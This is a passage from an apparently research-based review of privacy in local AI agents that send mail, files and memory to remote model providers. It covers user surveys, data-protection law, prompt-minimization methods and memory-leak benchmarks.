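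Averages also predict individual judgments poorly. When two participants judged the same scenario in the same role, with the same kind of sender, their answers matched on 59% of the versions, compared with 50% expected by chance. One person's answers in different scenarios matched 64% of the time. General traits such as age and attitude to AI did not reliably predict which sharing a person would accept, although people with a strong need for privacy reacted more strongly to identifiers.

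An agent might instead learn from its user's past decisions. In *CIDER*, Guo and colleagues tested how well 12 language models could predict a participant's decisions. GPT-5.4 had the best result. It was right 61.87% of the time with no history and 72.45% after seeing the participant's decisions in six other scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nearly as well. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on many home computers, never got above 59.70%.

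Some errors came from assuming that people are happy to share anything about themselves. Others came from applying a professional duty of confidentiality even though the participant had been relaxed about similar messages. In 261 of the 433 cases where a model got every version of a message wrong, it wrongly predicted a refusal every time, so a filter built on these predictions would often be too strict and sometimes too lax.

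Guo and colleagues also point out that the strongest predictors usually run on remote servers. An agent using one would first have to send the provider a record of its user's private decisions to learn what she would rather not send. A small local model avoids that disclosure but predicts less well.

### Beliefs about memory

People's expectations also depend on what they think the system does. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts from conversations and retrieves them later. Some believed the memory lasted only while one chat window stayed open. Others thought it went straight into the model's training data. A third group thought the model summarized conversations and stored the important points, which is closest to how such a memory works. Several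 didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

The first belief is risky with a local agent, because a user who opens a new chat to start afresh will still send her profile and memory files with the next request. The second can lead users to withhold things needlessly. Participants who understood the process correctly weren't always confident in it. One, who had described it in some detail, could delete a memory on the screen but said, "I remain skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database."

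Participants protected themselves mainly by leaving out identity numbers, bank card details, home addresses and unpublished research, or by erasing names before pasting text. They wanted to edit memories and decide which ones the model could use for a given answer. Several also worried that the model might infer facts they had never entered, such as their location or profession.

Watching what they type protects users much less with an agent. In the payday errand, the user typed one harmless question, and the program added the pay slip. A careful chatbot user who moves to OpenClaw may keep her old habits and assume they still protect her. The interviews can't show how common these beliefs are, since the participants were mostly students in their twenties and discussed a chatbot rather than a local agent.

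### What OpenClaw users worry about

Two studies did involve OpenClaw. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts from January to April 2026 and used GPT-5 mini to label 73,093 first-person accounts. Each label recorded which value was at stake, such as autonomy, affordability or privacy, and whether the user's experience had met it.

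About a tenth of the posts concerned what the agent could access and who controlled that access, including privacy and security. The experience met the user's values in 44.4% of these posts, compared with 77.3% of posts about what the agent could do by itself. Users who described a risk usually cited the access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered. One was afraid to connect the agent to company data. Another ran it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. A third user wrote, "I'll use my local inference models for internal stuff only."

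That last user used the type of information to decide what a remote model should receive, which is rare in this literature. Other users kept giving the agent more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. The study counts posts, so a few frequent posters may account for many of them, and people who rejected OpenClaw at the outset had less reason to post. The study also assigned each post only one main value, although a user who complained about cost might have been just as worried about privacy.

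In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw on invented files. Before starting, 14 were worried about the privacy of files or accounts. One task was to find a tuition deadline in a folder that also held receipts and financial aid records. Several students were uneasy that the agent had read financial documents unrelated to the question. Still, the students rated their wish for the agent to ask first at an average of only 2.85 out of 5 for this task, compared with 4.65 for emailing a professor.

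The students were cautious about information reaching another person. An email has a visible recipient. A file search feels like it happens inside the laptop, but with a remote model it also sends documents to a company. The researchers themselves rated the privacy risk of the file task as low, and they didn't ask the students about a model provider.

### The question researchers have not asked

The closest study designs involve other devices. *Privacy across the boundary* (2026) compares the risks people perceive when a smart-home assistant keeps data on the device, sends it to other machines in the home, or sends it over the internet to servers such as the provider's cloud. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025), a survey in the United States and Germany, covers eye-tracking data from augmented-reality glasses and smartphones. It lists an assistant's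 cloud and the employees of the company behind it as separate possible recipients. A study of agents would need that distinction, given how much more people would pay to avoid human readers.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) is closer to the case of a local agent with a remote model. Its home assistant runs locally and gets help from a cloud model behind a privacy shield. Users rated its privacy above that of a cloud assistant and close to that of a fully local one. The system's developers ran the study, and the ratings reflect perceived privacy, which depends partly on how the developers described the system.

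None of this work covers an agent that reads mail, files and memory to carry out an instruction. In published studies, no one seems to have asked users directly whether a local agent may send such material to a model provider.

The questions in such a study would be hard to word. Jin and colleagues point out that privacy in OpenClaw depends largely on how its owner sets it up, including which tools and data sources are active, so one general question would mean different things to different users. Participants would also need to know that an agent on their laptop sends text elsewhere. A better question would describe one task, such as booking the scan, show the text that leaves the laptop, and vary the provider's terms. It could also offer the option of sending less text for a slightly worse result, because people tend to ask for complete privacy when they see no downside to it.

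### Concern and behavior

In the ChatGPT survey, 82% of participants called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their personal finances. Researchers call this gap between stated concern and disclosure the privacy paradox. A provider could take it as proof that users don't mean their survey answers and that their behavior is a better guide.

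Contextual integrity makes it seem less contradictory for a person to describe a symptom to a chatbot to get an answer, yet object if the company passes the conversation to an insurer. Patients do the same with their doctors. Telling the chatbot shows at most that she accepted sharing the symptom with it for that purpose, under the terms she believed applied.

Many people are mistaken or unsure about those terms. More than 80% of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations. Those who did know used, on average, 0.34 more of five protective tools, such as temporary chats or deletion. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more tools. Zou concludes that knowledge leads people to protect themselves and concern does not.

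The figures support a weaker contrast. Moving from the lowest level of concern to the highest would add about 0.67 tools, twice the effect of knowledge. Protective behavior could also lead to knowledge, since people who open the privacy settings to change something learn the training policy there. All the factors together explained only 18% of the variation in protective behavior. Ignorance clearly explains part of the gap, but effort, price and a sense that protection is futile may explain much of the rest.

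People who install OpenClaw have given an agent access that most of the ChatGPT users refused. They are probably a different kind of user, and in return they get a completed task rather than a more personalized answer. But installing the program doesn't show that they accept everything it sends, since many of its requests include text they never see.

### Whether expectations can settle what is appropriate

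The word "expect" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in surveys. A user who expects a practice may mean that she predicts companies will follow it or that she thinks they ought to. The ChatGPT users predicted that their chats would not stay private, and they objected to that. If predictions determined what was appropriate, a company could justify any practice by making it widely known.

Users' demands are a better basis, but they vary. Guo and colleagues distinguish a privacy norm, which is a community's consensus about an information flow, from an individual's preference. Surveys collect preferences, which amount to a norm only if people largely agree and understand what they are judging. Neither condition holds here, because two people given the same message agreed only slightly more often than chance, and most assistant users don't know a basic fact about what happens to their text.

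Even a clear majority of users would not settle whether an information flow is appropriate, as the case of reporting contagious diseases showed. Under contextual integrity, users' expectations are evidence about existing norms and the interests at stake, but the flow itself must still be evaluated.

The studies are mostly useful for testing what companies and developers assume about their users. A developer can't reasonably claim that users have silently accepted having whole files uploaded when so many don't know what happens to their conversations. The vignette ratings count against secrecy in particular. The choice experiment suggests that a provider should disclose human review as prominently as training. None of the studies supports a single default for all users, because a setting that suits the average person will be wrong for a large minority.

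Guo and colleagues argue that the agent's user should not be the only authority when a message concerns someone else. In their data, the people discussed in the messages were no stricter on average than the senders. But across all roles, participants refused every version they saw in about one case in eight, including the vague version that identified nobody. A user who relies on the average will be wrong about some of her friends, and she can only find out which ones by asking them.

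## How much of the context a task needs

Data protection law limits how much personal data may be sent, because an organization may process only what its purpose requires. This limit does not depend on users' preferences. Lawyers apply it by judgment, but researchers have also found a way to measure which private details in a prompt a model does not need.

### Necessity in European and US law

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires organizations to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not to reuse it in ways that conflict with them (purpose limitation). It also requires data minimization, meaning that the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. The UK kept this wording in its own version of the law, and *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the UK's data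 protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies it to AI agents.

Whether a detail is necessary depends on the purpose, so data minimization means almost nothing when the purpose is very broad. An agent booking a heart scan can leave out the father's heart attack, but if its purpose is to help the user with her life, nearly every file on the laptop might be useful someday. The ICO lists overly broad purposes among the new risks of agents, because developers want their products to handle open-ended tasks. The purpose of a single turn is narrower, since the user has just said what she wants.

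Article 25 applies the principle to product design. By default, an organization must process only the data that each specific purpose requires. This covers how much data it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it, so these limits should protect even a user who never opens the settings. The article also requires protection by design, but takes the state of the art and the cost into account, so an organization doesn't have to use a method that isn't yet practical.

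In the United States, the best-known rule of this kind, the "minimum necessary" standard of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers only health care. It limits health information to what the intended purpose requires. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the standard binds covered entities, such as clinics and insurers, and the business associates that work for them. It does not apply when they give information to the patient.

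The heart clinic may therefore send her the whole letter. Once she has it, HIPAA does not restrict what her agent passes to a model provider. If the clinic used an agent to manage its appointments, the same provider would normally be the clinic's business associate, and the clinic would have to limit how much of the letter it sent.

Data from consumer fitness trackers mostly falls outside HIPAA too. Kodathala and colleagues point to two other laws that may apply. A Federal Trade Commission rule treats an unauthorized disclosure by a health app as a breach, and Washington State requires consent to collect or share consumer health data. Neither gives a developer a test for whether to include a particular detail in a request.

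### When a private person runs the agent

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data. A user who tells her agent to read her messages looks like a controller, but Article 2 exempts purely personal or household activities. The law's preamble gives correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as examples. Sorting messages and booking a scan are similar, so the user probably has no duty under the GDPR to minimize what her agent sends.

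Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show where the household exemption ends. In Lindqvist (2003), a Swedish church volunteer published a web page about her colleagues, including one who had injured her foot. The exemption did not apply because anyone on the internet could read the page. In Ryneš (2014), it did not apply because a man's home security camera also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite, so the filming was not a purely household activity. Sending a letter to one company under terms that restrict its use reaches far fewer people than a public web page, and seems closer to keeping an address book with an online storage service.

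Work is more clearly outside the scope of household activity. This includes the case of the manager whose agent opened a colleague's performance review. Her employer would normally be the controller of that review.

The exemption also doesn't cover the companies that serve the user, since according to the preamble, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. When an organization runs the agent, the model service is a processor for the personal data it receives, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD. But the agency warns that a service may also use the data for purposes unrelated to the organization's own, such as retraining or security.

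The guidance does not cover domestic use, which it notes may also have compliance implications, but its reasoning applies there fairly well. A provider that trains its model on a household user's letters, or stores them to look for misuse, does so for its own purpose and needs its own legal basis. To use information about the father's heart attack, it would also need one of the exceptions that allow the use of health data. The father also has rights against the provider, such as access and erasure, though he may never learn that it has his data.

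It is less clear whether the developer has a duty to minimize data. Article 25 binds controllers, while the preamble merely encourages product makers to design for data protection. The foundation behind OpenClaw receives no prompts or messages, so it can argue that it is not a controller of this data. If that is right, the user is exempt, the developer who chose the defaults has no direct duty to minimize, and the provider has duties but receives whatever the program sends.

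A regulator might not accept the developer's argument. In the Fashion ID case (2019), the Court of Justice held a company jointly responsible for data that a Facebook button embedded in its website sent to Facebook, even though the company never had access to that data. But that company ran its own website, whereas OpenClaw's developers publish a program that other people install and configure. Claude Code is closer to the Fashion ID case, because one company designs the program and receives the text.

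The ICO expects more of suppliers than of users because it doubts that members of the public have the knowledge or skills to maintain controls on an agent without help. Suppliers should therefore have good governance in place before they sell an agent, and should make sure it suits the customers and their tasks.

### Regulators' guidance on agents

*Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, a note by the Turkish law firm Egemenoglu, lists four authorities that published documents on agents between November 2025 and March 2026: the EU's data protection supervisor and the regulators of the UK, Spain and Turkey.

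The Spanish guidance illustrates minimization with a company that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Its agent could download the list, which would expose everyone else on it, or ask the organizer about that one person. Both methods serve the same purpose, and the difference is in how someone designed the task. The AEPD adds that the same would be true if a person did the checking.

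It also applies minimization to each operation within a task. Suppose an agent writes and sends a reply to an email. Checking the grammar requires the text of the reply but not the recipient's name. The agent needs the name when it sends the reply, which requires no analysis of the text.

Most agents are not built this way. In the to-do list errand, the third request needed only the few messages that called for action, but the agent sent all the messages again. The agent would have to remove old text between requests to send only what each one needs, even though this would break the provider's cache and raise the cost.

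The ICO says that an agent should not be given access to information just because it might be useful later. By that standard, an organization would struggle to justify including a user's whole profile in every request. The ICO also reports that some of the people it consulted wanted users to choose at the outset what an agent may see for each purpose, and perhaps to allow more access once it had proved reliable. Others favored wide access from the start because context helps an agent perform better and give more personal results.

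A local agent avoids part of this disagreement because it can have wide access to files on the laptop and still send little to the provider. Both regulators see promise in such designs. The AEPD suggests that a small language model could filter personal data between the steps of a task, before the data reaches an outside service. ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes a hypothetical agent that compares several contract offers for a user without handing over her personal information.

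The EU is also revising the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have changed the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company merely because someone else could identify the person. Under that version, a provider that received a letter with the patient's name replaced by a label might have had no GDPR duties toward her, even though her laptop could restore the name.

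The member states rejected that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization, the replacement of identifying details with stand-ins. The position also includes provisions on training AI with personal data, and safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, calls these provisions massive loopholes. If they become law, they may matter most to people whose consumer accounts allow training. Negotiations on the final text could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed on its own position, which it had not done by late October.

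### A formula for the smallest sufficient prompt

A developer who accepts all this guidance still has to decide whether the model needs the city on line three of a letter. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turned that question into one that a computer can answer. They look for the version of a prompt that reveals least while still producing a good enough answer:

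$$\max_{a \in A^n} \mathrm{Priv}\big(\tau(x;a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Util}\big(R(F(\tau(x;a)))\big) \geq \gamma$$

Here $x$ is the user's message, which contains $n$ private details. For each detail, the program picks one action from the set $A$, which consists of retaining, abstracting and redacting. The list of choices is $a$, and $\tau(x;a)$ is the message after the program applies them. $F$ is the model that answers, and $R$ puts the original details back into its answer. $\mathrm{Priv}$ measures privacy, $\mathrm{Util}$ measures the quality of the answer, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable quality.

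The formula has the same structure as the legal test. Data must be adequate for the purpose, which corresponds to the minimum quality $\gamma$, and otherwise as limited as possible, which corresponds to maximizing privacy. The formula also shows that what is necessary depends on how good an answer the user wants and which model gives it.

Redaction interferes with the user's task less than one might expect, because the missing details can be restored afterwards. If she wants a letter to her landlord, the model can address it to a label such as NAME, and the program on her laptop then fills in the real name. Redaction fails when the model has to reason with the detail that was removed.

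### Searching 27 versions

Suppose the user from the payday errand types, "I take home $3,460 a month from Omaha Family Dental and live in Omaha. How much is 30% of my pay, and what size of apartment would that rent here?" The prompt has three private details, and each can take three forms.

| Detail | Retained | Abstracted | Redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Omaha Family Dental | a dental practice | EMPLOYER |
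| City | Omaha | a mid-sized city in the Midwest | CITY |
| Pay | $3,460 | between $3,000 and $4,000 | PAY |

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions. Zhou and colleagues avoid testing them all with a search in two stages.

1. The program sends the original prompt to the model and keeps the answer as a standard for comparison.
2. It tests each detail separately, redacting it and then abstracting it while leaving the others as they are. If both changes spoil the answer, the program freezes the detail, which then stays in the prompt.
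3. It applies the strongest workable protection to all the remaining details at once and tests the result.
4. If the answer is too poor, it relaxes one detail by one step, from redacted to abstracted or from abstracted to retained. It tests the most private of the untried versions first and stops at the first that passes.

In the example, the pay freezes. Without the exact figure the model can't calculate that 30% is $1,038. Redacting the employer does no harm, and neither does redacting the city, so both begin the second stage fully redacted. With the pay fixed, 9 of the 27 versions remain. The search might then go like this:

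| Employer | City | Pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPLOYER | CITY | $3,460 | fails |
| a dental practice | CITY | $3,460 | fails |
| EMPLOYER | a mid-sized city in the Midwest | $3,460 | passes |

The first version fails because it removes both the city and the employer's name. The model needs one of them to estimate the rent, and either is enough because the employer's name includes "Omaha". Private details often overlap like this, so testing each one separately is not enough.

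A document with $n$ private details has $3^n$ versions, so a pay slip with 20 private details has about 3.5 billion. Freezing some details and stopping at the first success usually avoids most of the tests, but a long document can still require many.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to pick the more private of two versions, using 4,840 comparisons labeled by a larger model. They tested it on 150 pairs, each judged by at least five people. Its choices matched the human verdict on 71% of all pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least four in five people agreed. Fewer than four in five agreed on over half the pairs, so which version is more private is partly a matter of taste.

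### How much the models could do without

Zhou and colleagues ran the search for nine models on 533 prompts from four collections. ShareGPT (176 prompts) and WildChat (139) contain real requests to chatbots, each with at least three private details. The other two contain multiple-choice questions, from medical exams in MedQA (108) and about court decisions in CaseHOLD (110). GPT-4o found the private details and wrote the abstractions.

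GPT-4o also judged the chatbot answers by comparing each one with the answer to the original prompt. An answer passed if it covered all the key points of the request, whatever its wording. For an exam question, the model had to pick the right option in all five attempts.

These are the results for six of the models on the chatbot requests:

| Model | Redacted | Abstracted | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
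| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

GPT-5 needed only about one private detail in 17 exactly as the user had written it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models tolerate more minimization. But the trend is loose. Qwen2.5 7B could do without more of the details than Exaone, which is over four times its size. Most of the contrast between models comes from the smallest one, and part of that may have little to do with privacy. If a weak model answers poorly whatever the prompt contains, every version of the prompt fails and the search retains every detail.

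The trend helps people with a local agent. The powerful remote models, where sending everything would expose the most, need the fewest private details. A tiny model may need nearly all of them, but it can run on the laptop without sending them anywhere.

On the exam questions, the figures were higher still, with 98.0% of details redacted for GPT-4.1. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary errands, partly because the researchers kept only questions that all nine models, including the tiny one, had answered correctly five times. Even GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, could do without 87% of the 743 health details in the medical questions. Those details include the facts a doctor would use for a diagnosis, so the models may have relied on the answer options or on having seen the questions in training. Zhou and colleagues say future work should account for such contamination.

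The chatbot figures are also uncertain because GPT-4o judged each version only once, and the search accepted the first one that passed. If the judge wrongly passed 5% of bad answers, a search through ten bad versions would have a 40% chance of accepting one. If it wrongly rejected good answers, the search would keep details the model did not need, so it is hard to say whether the totals are too high or too low.

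Zhou and colleagues also tested whether someone could work out the hidden details from the remaining text. They gave the shortened prompts to two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini Flash 1.5, and asked them to guess the original words behind each replacement. They guessed correctly for 2.7% to 7.7% of redacted details, depending on the collection, and for 5.6% to 14.9% of abstracted ones. In another test, the models looked for details of a given type. On WildChat, their first guess at an occupation was right 85.4% of the time with the original text and 8.0% with the shortened one. For names, accuracy fell from 90.3% to zero.

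The attackers had a harder job than a real provider would, because they saw only one message. A provider may also have the user's account name, payment details and earlier conversations. In the example, it could probably learn from last week's chats that the mid-sized Midwestern city is Omaha.

### Predicting what a model needs

The search cannot protect a live request, because it has to query the model that the user wants to keep the details from. In the apartment example, it makes ten requests. The first contains the original prompt, six others each test a single detail, and the remaining three test combinations. Eight of the ten include the user's exact pay, and five name her employer. By the time the search has found the best version, the provider has received everything that version leaves out. In the experiments, GPT-4o also received the original prompts.

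An agent would have to predict the minimum before sending anything. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They gave each model a message, the private details in it and the possible replacements, and asked it to choose an action for every detail in one pass. Most predictions revealed more than the minimum that the search had found for GPT-5. The smallest model couldn't return its choices in the right format.

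The legal questions show how large the gap can be. This table compares what the search redacted for each model with what the same model chose to redact, out of 402 details:

| Model | Redacted by the search | Redacted by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 86.6% |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 0% |

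Most models tended to abstract details rather than redact them, even when the instructions stated that redaction protects more. GPT-4.1 abstracted 94.5% of the details and retained the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 left almost half of them unchanged. GPT-5 and Exaone, the two that reasoned before answering, came closest to the search. The contrast is probably sharper here than on everyday requests because the exam questions needed so few details.

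But a fair number of predictions, especially on the chatbot requests, hid more details than the search had and still led to an acceptable answer. The search therefore doesn't always find the minimum context a task needs.

A useful predictor would have to run on the user's own device, or it would move the disclosure to another company. It would also have to account for which model will answer, because GPT-5 can do a task without details that a weaker model needs, and a provider's update could change which details are needed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that providers release such a predictor with each model. A provider is well placed to build one, because it can run the search offline on invented or public prompts and use the results as training examples. But the provider would then be designing the tool that limits what it receives, so outsiders would need to test the predictor.

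The study used single messages, so it did not cover agent tasks, where the model may need more details partway through. In the payday errand, nobody could have known at the first request that the model would later need one date from a pay slip. A predictor for agents would have to decide again each time a tool returned something, often about documents with far more than three private details.

It would also make mistakes, but withholding a needed detail is less serious than sending an unneeded one. If the agent withholds a detail that the model needs, the answer is worse or the model asks for it, and the agent can send it in the next request. Once the agent sends an unneeded detail, the provider already has it. This is a reason to redact when in doubt, though most of the tested models did the opposite.

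Most work in 2026 has taken other approaches to the problem. Kodathala and colleagues mention brokers that minimize data before it leaves the device, systems that offer several levels of disclosure, and ToolMinimize, which rewrites what an agent sends to outside tools. Their own broker sends the model computed answers instead of raw fitness records, so it doesn't have to predict what the model needs. It can rely on fixed rules because its catalog has only 15 kinds of measurement, whereas a mailbox can contain almost anything.

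## Choosing which memories to send

Fixed rules are easier to apply to an agent's memory than to a mailbox, because the memory consists of notes about one person that the program can sort in advance. Suppose the user tells her agent, "Draft a letter asking my landlord to renew my lease for another year." The agent has stored six memories about her on the laptop. It could load them all, retrieve the three most similar to her request, or retrieve only those she has cleared for letters about her home. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

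| Memory | Similarity | Whole profile | Three most similar | Cleared for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her lease ends on June 30 | 0.74 | sent | sent | sent |
| She has paid her rent on time for four years | 0.66 | sent | sent | sent |
| She is getting divorced, and her husband has moved out of the apartment | 0.61 | sent | sent | kept back |
| She wants formal letters kept short | 0.38 | sent | kept back | sent |
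| She takes medicine for her heart | 0.12 | sent | kept back | kept back |
| Her sister is waiting for a biopsy result | 0.09 | sent | kept back | kept back |

The first method sends the provider six memories, and each of the others sends three. Retrieval by similarity sends the memory about the divorce but leaves out the one about her wish for short letters, which would have improved the draft.

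### Loading the whole profile

In its ordinary setup, OpenClaw sends all of MEMORY.md to the model with every request. This method is simple, and the model never lacks a saved memory it needs. But if the file mentions the biopsy of the user's sister, the provider receives that detail even when the user only wants help with a letter about a lease.

Profiles also grow without the user asking. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) cite an earlier finding that users had not initiated 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries, and that 28% of the entries contained personal information. They also audited five assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, by chatting with them as two invented people. The memory visible to users contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. In those products the company holds the memory. The user of a local agent has an advantage if she reads the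 memory file, because she can see everything in it.

Models also add guesses to user profiles. In a pilot for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 started with three facts about a user and built profiles with more than 120 inferred attributes over eight rounds of conversation. The pilot had only two invented users, and the models were told to keep earlier entries, which inflated the totals. Still, an agent that loads such a profile sends the provider claims about the user that she never made and that may be false.

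### Similarity and necessity

To search by similarity, a program uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. With $q$ for the request's list and $v_m$ for a memory's, the usual score is

$$S(q, v_m) = \frac{q \cdot v_m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v_m \rVert}$$

A score closer to 1 means the two lists are more alike. The program ranks all the memories by score and puts the top few into the context.

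The divorce scores well because the note mentions an apartment and someone moving out of it. The landlord doesn't need to know about the divorce to renew a lease, and the model doesn't need it to write the letter. If the husband's name is on the lease, the letter may have to mention that he has left, but not why. The score measures only whether two texts cover related topics, and a person's most sensitive facts are often related to her home, job or money.

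*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw's memory search on 200 tasks in which a memory from one area of life did not belong in another. Such memories clearly influenced 27.0% of the answers with GPT-4o-mini, 2.0% with GPT-5.1 and 79.5% with Qwen-3 8B, so the rate depends heavily on how well the model ignores the misplaced memories it receives.

The paper's remedy, MemGate, is a 35-megabyte filter between the memory search and the model. It compares the request with each candidate memory and weakens the parts of the list of numbers representing that memory that don't suit the task. The program then scores the memories again. With GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, the failure rate fell from 27.0% to 3.5%, while the score on LoCoMo, a test of long-term memory, rose from 38.9 to 40.8.

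These tests scored the answers, so they don't show how many unneeded memories reached the model. MemGate changes the ranking of memories but not how many the program sends. If the limit is three and only two are useful, the program still sends a third. To send fewer memories, a program also needs a way to return fewer than the limit allows, or none.

### Clearing memories for a purpose

The third method checks permission before it ranks anything. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system that works in this order and repeats the check when the agent calls a tool. In the lease example, each note would have a label listing the purposes it may be used for, and the note about the divorce would not be ranked for a housing letter.

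Deciding whether a new request serves an old purpose is hard. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni and Shahid, 2026) gives the example of a person who bought a desk for a temporary workspace. A rule might limit that memory to "this task". A request for a matching shelf is surely part of the same task, but it is less clear whether a request for a bookcase for a new apartment is.

Similarity also isn't enough to decide which memories to send. In a test on 24 pairs of invented requests, half of which continued the same task, a similarity threshold accepted 23 pairs, including at least 11 of the 12 it should have rejected. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 11 of the 12 matching pairs and none of the others. But it runs on Google's servers, so using it to screen memories would itself send Google information about them.

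The user could write the rules herself, but she may misunderstand them. In Tonni and Shahid's pilot, 20 classmates and friends of the researchers each chose a rule for the desk memory and saw a preview with one permitted and one blocked use. They then predicted two further uses, and half were wrong or unsure about at least one. No available rule would have allowed the blocked use in the preview, so that example gave them no information about the rule they had chosen. A more useful preview for the lease letter would show the user the divorce note and ask her whether to send it.

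### Where the search runs

Retrieval limits what the provider sees only if the search is private. A program that ranks memories by similarity has to embed all of them first. If it uses a remote embedding service, that company receives all six notes when the program builds its index, and each new request after that. Asking a remote model to read the whole file and pick the relevant notes also discloses all six. Either way, the biopsy note has left the laptop, even if only the three chosen notes then go to the model provider.

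The search can easily run locally, because the embedding model behind MemGate and the filter are both small enough for an ordinary laptop. The remote model can still trigger a search, and the provider then sees the search terms and the results but not the rest of the file. What an assistant reveals also depends on who can observe it. In an example from *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), an assistant uses a medical restriction to pick an appointment time. The booking service may see only the time, while a cloud host can see the assistant consult the restriction.

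The provider has already had many of these memories, because its own model wrote them during earlier conversations. That only somewhat weakens the case for withholding them, because a provider that deletes requests after 30 days will still always have a recent copy of a note that the agent sends every day. Notes that the user or a local model wrote may also be new to the provider, and all the notes will be new if the user has just switched providers.

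### How leaks add up

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole-profile method. The researchers invented 10 people with about 147 personal details each and put the person's full list at the start of every prompt. The model then had to write a message to, for example, a landlord, a bank or an employer's benefits office. On average, a task had about 7 details that belonged in the message and 84 that did not. GPT-5 judged which details belonged while playing three kinds of people, from very worried about privacy to unconcerned, and the researchers scored only the details on which all three agreed.

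Their measure is cumulative. It counts the share of a person's details that the model reveals at least once in a message where they don't belong. For GPT-5 this was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, it reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different details in response to identical prompts. If a detail has probability $p$ of slipping into any one message, the chance that it slips out at least once in $n$ messages is

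$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each message has a 2% chance of containing something wrong, the chance that at least one of 40 messages does is 55%. A user who checks a few drafts and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned little about how often problems will occur over a year of use.

Among the other models, GPT-4o leaked least, at 14.8% over five runs, but it included only 44% of the details its messages needed. Qwen-3 32B included 58% and leaked 69.1%. In a message to a landlord about lease terms, a model included the state board's suspension of the user's nursing license. In another, to an employer's benefits office, it included a divorce case number.

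*CIMemories* measures what models leak in the messages they write, but the company running the model received all 147 details with every request, however discreet the message was. The paper's labels for what is appropriate to share apply only partly to the provider. A model may need some facts that a landlord shouldn't learn, such as the highest rent the user would accept. But it's hard to see why it would need a weight loss record to apply for a bank loan, and one model included that in its message.

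In another experiment, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the needed details in GPT-5's prompt fixed and gradually added unneeded ones. Leaks rose steadily, while the share of needed details in the messages stayed about the same. So the extra memories didn't help, at least in this test, and removing them would reduce both exposure and leakage.

The data has weaknesses. The people are invented, and GPT-5 generated the labels and was also one of the models tested. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) rejected the dataset for its experiments because many of the memories make sense only together and a large share of the published labels are blank.

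*CI-Work* asked a similar question about office agents that retrieve emails, chats and meeting notes. Each of its 125 scenarios normally has four entries that the agent must pass on and four that it must not. Across nine models, the agent disclosed at least one forbidden entry in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The researchers then tested GPT-5 with 1 to 12 entries of each kind. As the number grew, leaks occurred in more cases, although the model leaked a smaller share of the forbidden entries. It also passed on much less of what the recipient needed.

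More entries give a model more chances to leak something. If GPT-5 had leaked each of the usual four forbidden entries independently, at its average rate of 11.2%, about 38% of cases would have had a leak. The actual figure was 27.8%, so its leaks tended to occur together in the same message. The experiment added needed and forbidden entries in equal numbers, so it can't show which kind caused the leaks. *CIMemories* offers better evidence on this because it varied only the unneeded details.

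*CI-Work* measures leakage too, so the falling share of leaked entries doesn't show that the provider receives fewer forbidden entries. An agent that retrieves 12 forbidden entries has exposed all 12 to the provider, even if it mentions only one to a colleague.

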